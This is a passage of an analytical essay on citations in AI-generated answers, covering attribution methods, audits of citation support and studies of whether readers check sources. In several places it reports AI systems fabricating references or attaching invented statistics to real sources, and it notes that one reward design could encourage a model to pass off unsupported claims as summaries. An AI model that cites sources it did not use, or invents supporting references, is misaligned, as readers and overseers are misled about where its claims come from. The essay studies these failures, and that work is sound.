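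Adding citations after an answer is written doesn't necessarily make them worse at supporting its claims. When Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and a retriever then pick a passage for each sentence, citation recall was only 26.7%, though the answers were nearly as correct as those written from documents. But *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a test in which researchers removed the citations from larger models' answers and had a small add-on to another model supply new ones.

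| Model that wrote the answer | Citations from | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | The same model | 61.4 | 58.1 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | The add-on | 54.8 | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | The same model | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | The add-on | 54.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 |

The two kinds of citation have nearly equal F1 scores (the harmonic mean of recall and precision), although the add-on had no part in writing the answers and had no information about what influenced them. Citation recall and precision therefore can't show whether a model used its sources.

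### Values copied from data

When the source is a table, the model doesn't have to type the facts itself. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen et al., 2023) describes SymGen, which gives the model structured data and asks it to write text with placeholders that name fields in the data. A separate parser then replaces each placeholder with the field's value. The model might write that the town has [A: diesel buses] buses, and the parser would insert 84. Placeholders can also contain arithmetic, so the saving per mile could appear as [B: cost] subtracted from [A: cost].

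The parser can't miscopy a number, but the model can still name the wrong field. A reader who hovers over a value sees which field it came from. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 summaries of basketball games for each of two models and found more than 99% correct. A simple program that searched the finished text for matching values got only 35% and 46% right, because a basketball table contains the same number in many places.

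SymGen can't guarantee that the words around a number are correct. "Electric buses save $0.30 a mile over diesel" and "Diesel buses save $0.30 a mile over electric" could contain the same placeholder. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be "verifiable but incorrect". The method also needs data in labelled fields, which rules out most web pages. It sometimes reduced quality as well. GPT-3.5's score on 32 questions about company finances fell from about 94% to 66%, though GPT-4's fell much less.

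The researchers also tested whether the links help people check. They showed each of 60 people four basketball summaries alongside the data, two with links on the numbers and two without. Some summaries contained a planted error, made by swapping one reference for another whose value was within two units. Participants earned a reward for each correct verdict.

With the links, people took 20% less time, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no better at spotting errors. The time saved helps someone with many summaries to check, but the extra confidence was unwarranted. The study used only five original summaries and one kind of planted error, which a careful reader could find by comparing numbers, so it provides little evidence about errors in the surrounding words.

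### Testing whether the model used the source

SymGen can show where an inserted value came from because a program copies it. When a model writes the sentence itself, finding out where the content came from requires an experiment. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement, and they propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it by some other route. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

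They tested the second condition on Command R+ by planting words from an answer in another document. The questions came from Google users, and the planted phrases were usually two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The phrase "Emperor penguin" alone, for example, shouldn't count as evidence about which penguin is largest. How often the model cited the altered document depended on which document received the phrase.

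| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random | 12% (116 of 936) |
| Relevant, but uncited in the original answer | 57% |
| Cited in the original answer for something else | 55% |

The first row is the clearest evidence, because a random document with two stray words added does not support the claim. The other two rows are harder to interpret. A passage about large penguins with "Emperor penguin" added at the end comes much closer to supporting the claim, and a hurried human might cite it too. The abstract's statement that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness therefore seems too strong.

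Cohere's prompt for the model may explain part of the result. It has the model predict which documents are relevant, predict which to cite, write the answer without citations, and then write it again with them. In the last step, the model could easily just look for documents with matching words, even if it had used the right document when it first wrote the answer.

The test was also limited because the researchers could score only the 63% to 70% of new answers in which the original phrase reappeared. They ran a compressed version of the model, and the full version may behave differently. They also assumed that adding a document doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and they say verifying this would require looking inside the model.

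Wallat and colleagues describe citations that a system finds after writing its answer as unfaithful "by design", because the search plays no part in producing the answer. This is right for sentences that a system like RARR leaves unchanged, but less clearly right for those it edits, because the retrieved snippet is the reason for the new wording.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure influence directly and ignore what the model cites. They distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to make it. Their method removes parts of the input and observes how the probability of the original statement changes:

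1. Split the supplied documents into d sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences to keep. Record it as a list v, with vⱼ = 1 if sentence j stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Ask the model how probable its original statement is, given only the sentences that remain. Call this f(v).
4. Repeat with other random subsets.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the results from the subsets.

The formula, called a surrogate model, is linear:

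log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side converts probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, to an unbounded scale so that a linear formula can fit them. Each weight wⱼ is the score for sentence j, and estimates how much that sentence raised the probability of the statement. The fitting method, Lasso, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 source sentences, 32 random subsets were enough, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would take 98 runs.

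In the bus example, suppose the system had misread report A and written that the town has 64 diesel buses. A search for supporting passages would find none. ContextCite should point to the sentence in A that the system misread, so the council would know where to look. If the model had instead relied on memory, removing sentences from the sources would barely change the probability of it writing that claim, and no source would get a high score.

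A high score therefore shows influence, but someone still has to check whether the sentence supports the claim. The scores are also only as good as the linear formula, which should fit less well when two reports state the same fact, since removing either one changes little while the other remains. The researchers test the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences together and measuring how far the probability of the original statement falls. This test is more direct than any available for citations that a model writes itself.

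The computation ContextCite requires is one reason not to run it on every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that the method must learn a new surrogate for each example. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for similar measurements with shortcuts such as substituting a smaller model, but loses some accuracy. ContextCite also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which are available to a developer but not to the council member reading the answer.

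### Rewarding citations in training

Developers can also train a model to cite well. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) is an early example. A recent one is *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trains a deep research agent with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight reports for each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring reports more likely. The total reward has four parts:

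R = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

To calculate the citation part, another language model acts as a judge. For a claim with citations, it scores recall as 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and precision as 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The program combines the two scores for each claim:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

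The average F1 makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends on whether the citation numbers match documents the agent retrieved, whether the cited passages of the report are long enough to be meaningful, how evenly the citations are spread, and whether there are at least six different ones. So only 12% of the total reward (0.2 × 0.6) depends directly on whether the citations fit the claims, and another 8% depends on features a reader could see without opening a source.

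The judge's standard for support is looser than the AIS test. Zhu and colleagues tell the judge to choose "fully supported" if *most* of the information in the statement comes from the source, whereas AIS annotators had to reject a statement for one altered detail. The judge also counts a cited text as relevant if it supports *some* key points.

The treatment of uncited claims matters more for the bus answer. The judge first decides whether the claim needs a citation. Its prompt requires one for concrete factual claims, numbers, comparisons and similar statements, but exempts introductory phrases, transitions, restatements of the question, and summaries of claims that already have citations. The paper's description of the reward also exempts reasoning steps. An exempt sentence gets the full score of 1, and an uncited sentence that needs a citation gets 0.

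The first two sentences of the bus answer would score 1. The claim that the town would save money over ten years might or might not need a citation, because it is both a factual prediction and a step in reasoning. The recommendation fits neither list well. If the judge required citations for both, the average would be 0.5. If it exempted both, the average would be 1, even though no source supports the part of the answer that the council will act on.

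Because this reward exempts such sentences, it doesn't train the model to draw its conclusions carefully. It could even encourage the model to present an unsupported claim as a summary or an inference. Zhu and colleagues don't report that happening, and the content reward includes some criteria for reasoning, so the overall effect is unclear.

Training raised citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions from 83.9% to 91.5% and recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. The paper's main comparisons change the content criteria but keep the citation reward, so they can't show how much of the gain came from that reward. Nothing in the paper checks whether a cited passage influenced the claim, so an agent that wrote a claim from memory and then cited a retrieved passage that happened to support it would earn full marks.

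The table below compares the six methods on whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim came from it. It leaves out whether the claim is true, because none of the methods can establish that.

| Method | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did the claim come from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers written with the answer | Yes, if a program checks the number against the supplied passages | No guarantee | No guarantee; planted words can attract the citation |
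| Verbatim quotes (GopherCite) | Yes, and the wording is exact | Likely after training and selection, but not guaranteed | No guarantee; the model writes the claim first |
| Sources found after writing (RARR) | Yes, at the time of the search | Often not, even after editing | Only where the source led to an edit |
| Values copied from data (SymGen) | Yes, for each inserted value | The value matches its field; the words around it may be wrong | Yes for the value, with no guarantee for the rest |
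| Removing parts of the input (ContextCite) | Yes, because it scores only supplied text | Not tested | Estimated directly |
| Rewards in training (DeepRubric) | Encouraged by the reward | Encouraged, by a loose standard and with exemptions | Not tested |

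## How often the cited source supports the claim

No method of attaching citations guarantees that a source supports the claim, so someone has to check real answers to find out how often it does. Rao and colleagues cite an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), in which Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Results from later audits of much newer systems range from under 25% to 94%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted.

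### Auditing by machine

A research report can contain more than a hundred links, and trained annotators need over a minute to check even a short answer. Recent auditors have therefore automated the work. The procedure in *Cited but Not Verified*, by researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers, has five steps:

1. An AI agent with web search answers research questions in reports with links.
2. A parser, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, splits each report into sentences and pairs the sentences with links.
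3. Another program fetches the text of each linked page and records whether the link works.
4. A language model acting as a judge decides whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
5. The judge then decides whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

Each test gives a 1 or a 0, and the score is the share of 1s.

The second step is hard because writers often put one link at the end of several sentences. The parser assigns such a link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Suppose the bus answer were one paragraph with a single link to report A at the end. The parser would pair A with all four statements, and only the count of 84 buses would pass, for a score of 25%. If the link came straight after the count, the parser would pair A with only that statement, and the score would be 100%. The rule is reasonable because human readers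 face the same ambiguity, but it makes the score depend partly on layout.

The software also tests each link separately, so the sentence about saving $0.30 a mile would fail twice if it cited both A and B.

### Links to pages that don't exist

Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of links from deep research agents were hallucinated, meaning dead with no archived copy, compared with 4.8% for simpler search systems. But they tested only two deep research agents, and nearly three-quarters of those agents' links came from Google's, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for the simpler systems. The result is therefore better evidence about one Google product in 2025 than about deep research agents in general.

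The share of dead links also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% on mathematics questions and 17.4% on healthcare questions, where a reader may have more at stake.

Newer models seem to invent fewer links. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many of the links cited in real conversations had appeared in the model's search results. The share was 92.7% for GPT-4o, 93.8% for GPT-4.1 and 98.5% for GPT-5. The shares that had not appeared, 7.3% for GPT-4o and 6.2% for GPT-4.1, are close to the 8.8% and 5.4% of links that Rao and colleagues classed as hallucinated for the search versions of those models. The match is only suggestive, because a link can be real without coming from a search.

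Academic references show a similar improvement. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that mid-2025 systems had proposed and human experts had not. Only 211 were fully correct. Most of the rest pointed to real papers but had wrong bibliographic details, and 22 were fabricated. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 later got all 40 of its new references right, though on only one of the eight projects. A perfect score on 40 references is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's references are more verifiable at higher reasoning effort.

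Automated checkers also make mistakes, and two with similar F1 scores can give quite different counts of hallucinated references. *CiteAnchor* (2026) compares two such checkers on the same set of references. One wrongly flagged 149 valid references and missed 23 hallucinated ones, so its count was 126 too high. The other wrongly flagged 54 and missed 89, so its count was 35 too low.

### Working links, unsupported claims

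Frontier models did well on the first two tests in *Cited but Not Verified* and much worse on the third. The researchers drew their questions from DeepResearch Bench, which asks for research reports, and BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that browse the web. These are the results for eight of the 14 models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
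| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The paper's headline range of 39% to 77% covers the 11 frontier models. The three open-source models scored between 24% and 51%, and they often failed to produce a cited report. Newer models did not reliably score higher, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

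The paper calls the third score "factual accuracy", which is misleading. The judge gives a 0 if the page contradicts the claim, if the page doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. Counting unmentioned claims as failures is right for a measure of support, but a score of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false.

Some of the failures may come from the audit rather than the models. For the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't say whether the same limit applied to the support test. If it did, any figure past that point would have counted as absent, and the support scores would be too low.

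The paper also doesn't name the judge. The researchers say they calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. The sample size is unclear too. They describe a set of 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions and would fit 30 per model.

I consider the contrast between the second and third columns the most reliable result. All 14 models show a gap, and the weaknesses in the audit would have to be very large to account for the 46-point gap for GPT-5.4. I have much less confidence in the exact percentages.

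### The effect of more searching

The same researchers repeated the support test with two models, setting seven different limits on the number of tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search) the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
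| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. The paper attributes the decline to information overload, in which a model with many sources can still find relevant pages but increasingly mixes up which claim came from which page.

Hirsch and colleagues provide some independent evidence for that explanation. In the three open-source systems they studied, components working on one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, summaries of single pages had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences, even though a small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote them. In AI-Q, the Nvidia system, summaries that combined all the pages from a search had errors in 62.0%. An agent that searches more has more pages to combine. But these are different systems with different models, so the comparison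 doesn't isolate the effect of combining pages.

The scoring method could also cause part of the decline. A longer investigation probably leads to more sentences that draw on several sources. The audit tests each link separately, so a correct sentence with three links could count as three failures.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because the paper gives no citation counts for these scores. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two tool calls would fit 11 supported citations out of 14, and in that case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. GPT-5.4's score also falls mostly at the two ends of the table, dropping less than 9 points between 10 and 100 calls, while Claude's falls more steadily. Since both models got worse, I think the decline is probably real, but I wouldn't rely on the figure of 62 points.

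Even if the decline is real, the shallow report isn't necessarily better for the user. GPT-5.4's scores at 150 calls are consistent with about 20 supported citations out of 120. That report would contain more supported claims than a shallow one with 11 out of 14, but the reader would have to find them among about 100 unsupported ones.

### Why the audits disagree

Other audits have reported much higher scores. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 systems from April and May 2025 on 100 tasks written by experts. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked the papers that the models GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 cited in answers to biomedical research questions. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, graded reports against checklists that experts helped write.

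| Audit | What it counts | What passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Statements with a link | The page gives sufficient evidence | 39–94%, mostly 78–94% |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | Pairs of sentences and links | The page supports the specific facts | 24–77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues, AI-Q | Sentences that need a citation | The cited sources support the sentence | 64.5% |
| Hirsch and colleagues, AI-Q | Citations | The citation helps to support its sentence | 87.6% |
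| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations to real papers | Full support | 37.4% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations to real papers | Full or partial support | 84.1% |
| *DRACO* | Items on a weighted checklist | The report cites suitable primary documents | 42–65% |

The two rows for *OpenBioRQ* describe the same 4,649 citations. Its automated judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as citing the wrong paper. An auditor could therefore report a support rate of 37% or 84%, depending on how they treated partial support. That gap is about as large as the one between the two main audits. The AIS test requires the lower figure, because one altered detail is enough to fail. That strictness seems right for a council member deciding whether to trust a number, but it is probably excessive for a reader who only wants to find the relevant paper.

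In the AI-Q experiment, recall was 23 points lower than precision, probably mainly because uncited sentences lower recall but not precision. Du and colleagues count only statements that have a link, so a system can score well by citing a few easy facts and leaving the rest of the report uncited. GPT-4.1 with search scored 87.8% with an average of only 4.4 supported citations per task, while Google's deep research agent scored 81.4% with an average of 111.

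*DREAM* (2026) uses a measure of citation integrity that accounts for claims without a source. Two open-source agents scored only 4.78 and 1.03 out of 100, mainly because they rarely cited anything. One of them had the best factuality score of the three agents compared, so a poor citation score can reflect a lack of links in a fairly accurate report.

The audits also tested different kinds of system. Du and colleagues tested four commercial research agents as products, along with 12 models with search tools. *Cited but Not Verified* ran every model in the researchers' own agent, with instructions on citation format and a minimum amount of searching, so its score for GPT-5.4 is not a score for ChatGPT. The difference between a product and a model can be large. *Sources of Truth* (2026) put the same mental health questions to public products and to models through their APIs. ChatGPT gave an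 average of 22.0 citations per response, while GPT-5.4 mini gave 3.8 through the API and often didn't search at all. Some of that gap may come from the model rather than the interface, because ChatGPT may not have been running GPT-5.4 mini.

Judge errors are a less likely explanation for Du and colleagues' high scores. On 100 examples, their judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of the citations they considered supporting and 92% of those they didn't. At those rates, a system whose citations supported the claim half the time would score 52%. Model improvements can't explain the gap either, because the older systems scored higher.

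Dead links may account for some of the failures in this audit. Rao and colleagues tested links from reports on the same benchmark and found that 18.5% of those from Google's agent were dead. Du and colleagues had judged a similar share of that agent's citations, 18.6%, to be unsupported. Some of the pages may have disappeared between the two studies, and the match could be a coincidence. Even so, a single support score can hide the difference between a page that no longer loads and one that loads but doesn't support the claim.

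Rao and colleagues' range of 78% to 94% for this benchmark also leaves out three Perplexity search models. Two of them, which reason before answering, scored 39.4% and 48.7%, about as low as the weaker frontier models in *Cited but Not Verified*.

Unlike the other audits, *DRACO* uses its citation items to test whether a report cites primary documents, such as a company's own filings. A report could therefore lose marks for accurately citing a newspaper, or might gain them for citing the right filing for the wrong claim. Perplexity's product came first on Perplexity's own benchmark, so the result calls for some caution. Changing the judge from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 also lowered that product's overall score from 70.5% to 50.4%, though it stayed in first place with all three judges. Comparisons within one audit therefore seem safer than comparisons between audits. *DRBench Pro* (2026) similarly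 warns about differences in settings, model versions and definitions.

### What a failed citation can mean

A missing or wrong citation may mean the model invented the claim, or that it found the claim in a source and lost track of which one. Hirsch and colleagues distinguished these cases by tracing each error to its origin. About 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's finished reports were hallucinations, compared with 31% in AI-Q's. Most of the rest involved information the agent had received but cited badly. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of a web page.

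By contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. A common error was attaching a precise, invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was 7.1%, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent on the same 20 tasks. Yet its reports were competitive with MS-Agent's on DeepResearch Bench's quality measure. A reader with only the finished report couldn't easily tell whether an unsupported claim came from a misplaced footnote or a made-up number.

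*OpenBioRQ* found no detectable association between whether a citation led to the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise grounded. The paper treats wrong citations as a problem of linking claims to sources, separate from the quality of the reasoning. It presents the result as a failure to find a connection, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

### Two readings of the error rates

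On a sceptical reading, cited answers are much less reliable than they look, and even the favourable audit supports this. In Du and colleagues' tests, Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per task with an accuracy of 81.4%, which implies roughly 25 unsupported citations in a typical report. If the stricter audits are closer to the truth, a link picked at random has about an even chance of leading to a page that doesn't fully support the sentence.

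On an optimistic reading, people know about these errors because the answers carried citations. The links let the auditors compare thousands of sentences with the cited pages and find differences between models that readers could not see from the prose alone. Developers can also act on the results. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's final agent extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and the quality of the reports hardly changed.

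I think both readings are correct, because they concern different uses of a citation. The error rates are a good reason not to treat a link as proof. Being able to measure them is an advantage over uncited text, but mainly for people who audit many answers. The council member can't tell from an average error rate whether the link beside her figure of 84 buses supports it, so she has to open report A.

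## Whether readers open the sources

When Google Search shows an AI answer, people rarely open the pages it cites. Pew Research Center (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, about one in five of their Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked a cited source on only 1% of their visits to results pages with a summary.

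The app recorded web addresses, so Pew's researchers had to infer the clicks. They ran each search again in April and saved up to three of the links cited in the summary. If the next page a person visited matched one of those links, the researchers counted it as a click. This method misses clicks on a fourth source, or on a source that Google had replaced by April. It may also overcount a little, because a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results was counted as a summary source. The true rate could differ from 1%, but such clicks would be common only if the errors were very large.

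People who saw a summary also clicked ordinary search results less often, on 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session more often, on 26% of visits compared with 16%. Part of the gap may come from what people were searching for. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and someone who types the name of a website usually means to click on it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses the same data and reports that the differences remain after controlling for features of the query, but it makes no causal claim.

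Readers who don't open a source aren't necessarily misled. The summary may be right, the question may not matter much, or they may check the answer with another search. Some people may also click to read more rather than to check the answer. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports weak evidence that suggests this: users clicked citation links slightly more often in reports that a language model had rated as high quality, though the association was tiny (r = 0.026). Google's summaries are short, with a median of 67 words, and appear unrequested, so people who request a long report from a deep research agent may well open more of its sources.

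### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested whether citations make people trust an answer more, and recorded who looked at the citations. They recruited 303 people online, and each person typed ten of their own questions into a website. ChatGPT answered, and the website cut each answer to at most three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw answers with no citations, one citation or five.

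The website found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. Some participants saw those pages cited, while others saw pages chosen at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

Participants trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust compared with no citations. The body of the paper is less clear about this. Its only explicit comparison of the two is limited to answers whose random citations someone had checked, and average trust in those (7.55) did not differ significantly from trust in answers without citations (7.73).

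Checking took very little effort in this experiment. Each citation was a bare number, and the web address appeared when a participant moved the mouse over it. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over the number as a check, whether or not the participant then opened the page. Participants checked 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once.

A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over it. So unless the lower trust in random citations was a chance difference between the groups, it must have come from people who moved the mouse over a citation. Some of them may have noticed an absurd web address and then trusted later answers less as well.

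Participants also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Because participants chose when to check, this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted this result because they expected people to check answers they already doubted. They based this on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

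Suppose a participant reads ten answers, rates nine 8, and rates one odd-sounding answer 5. If she checks only the odd one, the checked answer will have a lower rating than the rest even if checking didn't change her rating. The researchers controlled for demographics and for random citations, but neither control accounts for how odd an answer sounded. To tell whether checking lowers ratings or odd-sounding answers simply get both lower ratings and more checks, an experimenter would have to decide at random who sees the evidence.

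*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. One group saw the answers without references and another saw them with clickable ones. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. This effect is small, but about twice that of presenting the same text as an ordinary search result not written by AI.

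Participants in the reference group saw some answers with Google's original references and others with a reference that Li and Aral had made broken, invalid or hallucinated. The bad reference lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that references give an answer a "veneer of rigor" even when they are worthless.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested. Li and Aral replaced only one reference per answer, so the others could still have been good. For two of the nine questions they changed nothing, because Google's references were already hallucinated. Participants were paid a fixed $2.40, which gave them little reason to open links, and half finished the whole survey in about 11 minutes, which left little time to do so. The result is good evidence that casual readers miss a bad reference, but weak evidence about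 careful ones. Replacing only one reference may also explain why trust barely fell here but did fall in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where every citation in the random condition was irrelevant.

The extra trust would do less harm if more citations meant more accurate answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no significant correlation between citation rate and accuracy. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and an accuracy of 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro had rates of 84.7% and 93.7%. With only six models, a correlation would have to be very strong to be significant, so this is weak evidence that no connection exists. Still, the result gives readers no reason to treat frequent citations as a sign of accuracy.

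### When a check is worth the effort

Leaving a source unopened can be a sensible decision. A check takes time, and it helps only if the claim is wrong, the check reveals the error, and acting on the error would have cost something. Let *c* be the cost of checking, *p* the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss from acting on it. Checking is worthwhile when:

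p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the smallest loss that justifies a check:

L > c / (p × d)

Suppose the council member values her time at $30 an hour. Finding out how many diesel buses the town has would take her 20 minutes without a link, or $10 of her time, and 4 minutes with a link to report A, or $2. Suppose also that she would catch 80% of errors by checking. These figures are invented, like the rest of the bus example.

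| What she sees | Cost of a check | Her estimate of the chance of error | Loss that justifies a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | $10 | 5% | Over $250 |
| A link | $2 | 5% | Over $50 |
| A link that reassures her | $2 | 1% | Over $250 |
| The passage beside the claim, which also reassures her | $0.25 | 1% | Over $31 |

A reader who only wants to mention the 84 buses in conversation can reasonably skip the link, since a mistake might embarrass her slightly, but she should open the report if the council is about to order 84 electric buses.

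The third row shows how a citation can fail to encourage checking. The link cuts the effort of checking to a fifth, but if it also makes an error seem a fifth as likely, she will check no more often than she would without it. If the link doesn't make the claim more reliable, she will then skip checks that were worth making. Li and Aral measured only a small effect on trust, so the two changes probably don't cancel out exactly for most people, though a trust rating doesn't convert directly into a probability.

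The formula also helps explain why participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment looked at so few citations. They asked whatever they liked and did nothing with the answers, so an error would have hardly affected them. Many Google searches are probably similar.

Checking every citation can take a long time, even if each check is quick. In the English-language responses that *Sources of Truth* examined, the median was 10 to 12 citations for each of the three products, and responses to medication questions averaged 44. At four minutes each, 11 citations would take 44 minutes and 44 would take almost three hours. Few people would spend that long on one answer, so most have to choose which claims to check.

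People also tend to count only their own losses. If the number of buses is wrong, most of the loss may fall on the town's taxpayers, or on later readers if the council member forwards the answer. She could make a reasonable decision for herself and still check less than they would want.

### Making checks cheaper, or compulsory

Showing the evidence next to the claim is the most direct way to reduce the time needed to check it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees several chatbot designs, including one in which clicking a citation opens a panel with an excerpt from the cited page and a link to it. The last row of the table uses an assumed reading time of 30 seconds for such an excerpt. An excerpt can leave out context that would reveal an error. But even if it revealed only 50% of errors instead of 80%, a possible loss of $50 would be enough to justify reading it, compared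 with $250 for opening the page.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar design for data analysis, in which a chatbot shows how it derived a claim when the user hovers over it, so the user doesn't have to read the code. Quoting sources can also help, because Worledge and colleagues found that people verify quotations faster than paraphrases.

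Ding and colleagues' experiment suggests that making checks easier has a limited effect. Moving a mouse over a number takes about as little effort as a check can, and participants still didn't do it for 90% of answers. Easier checks should help most when an error would matter to readers but the effort of opening a page puts them off.

Another approach is to require a check before the user can continue. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a system that does this for systematic literature reviews, which survey research using a documented method. CoSLR drafts research questions, searches for papers and writes a report, but pauses at several points until the researcher confirms the work so far.

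Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes. Islam and colleagues asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Of the 63, 22 (35%) chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Self-described researchers chose 4 or 5 less often than the others (30.0% compared with 43.5%), but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

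Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept unverified text. The question doesn't quite measure that, since someone can trust a summary and still check it before publishing. The study also relied on self-reports after a short trial with no real review at stake, and didn't observe whether anyone checked. Even so, the ratings are a good reason to doubt that compulsory checkpoints are enough, because a user can pass each CoSLR checkpoint with a single confirmation, without reading anything.

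Islam and colleagues suggest stronger checkpoints at the stages where an error would do most harm. For example, the system could make the user open a cited source or confirm particular claims against the evidence. This fits the cost-benefit account, because it puts the most effort where *L* is large. They haven't tested the idea, and they cite earlier research in which similar demands reduced overreliance but people rated the interface less useful. A company competing for customers may be reluctant to add such checkpoints.

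### Outsiders who check later

Optimists answer the evidence that few readers check citations by pointing out that one person can expose a false reference for everyone. Suppose 10,000 people read a report and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking a particular citation. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody checks it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. On this view, a published citation can support oversight even if almost every reader ignores it.

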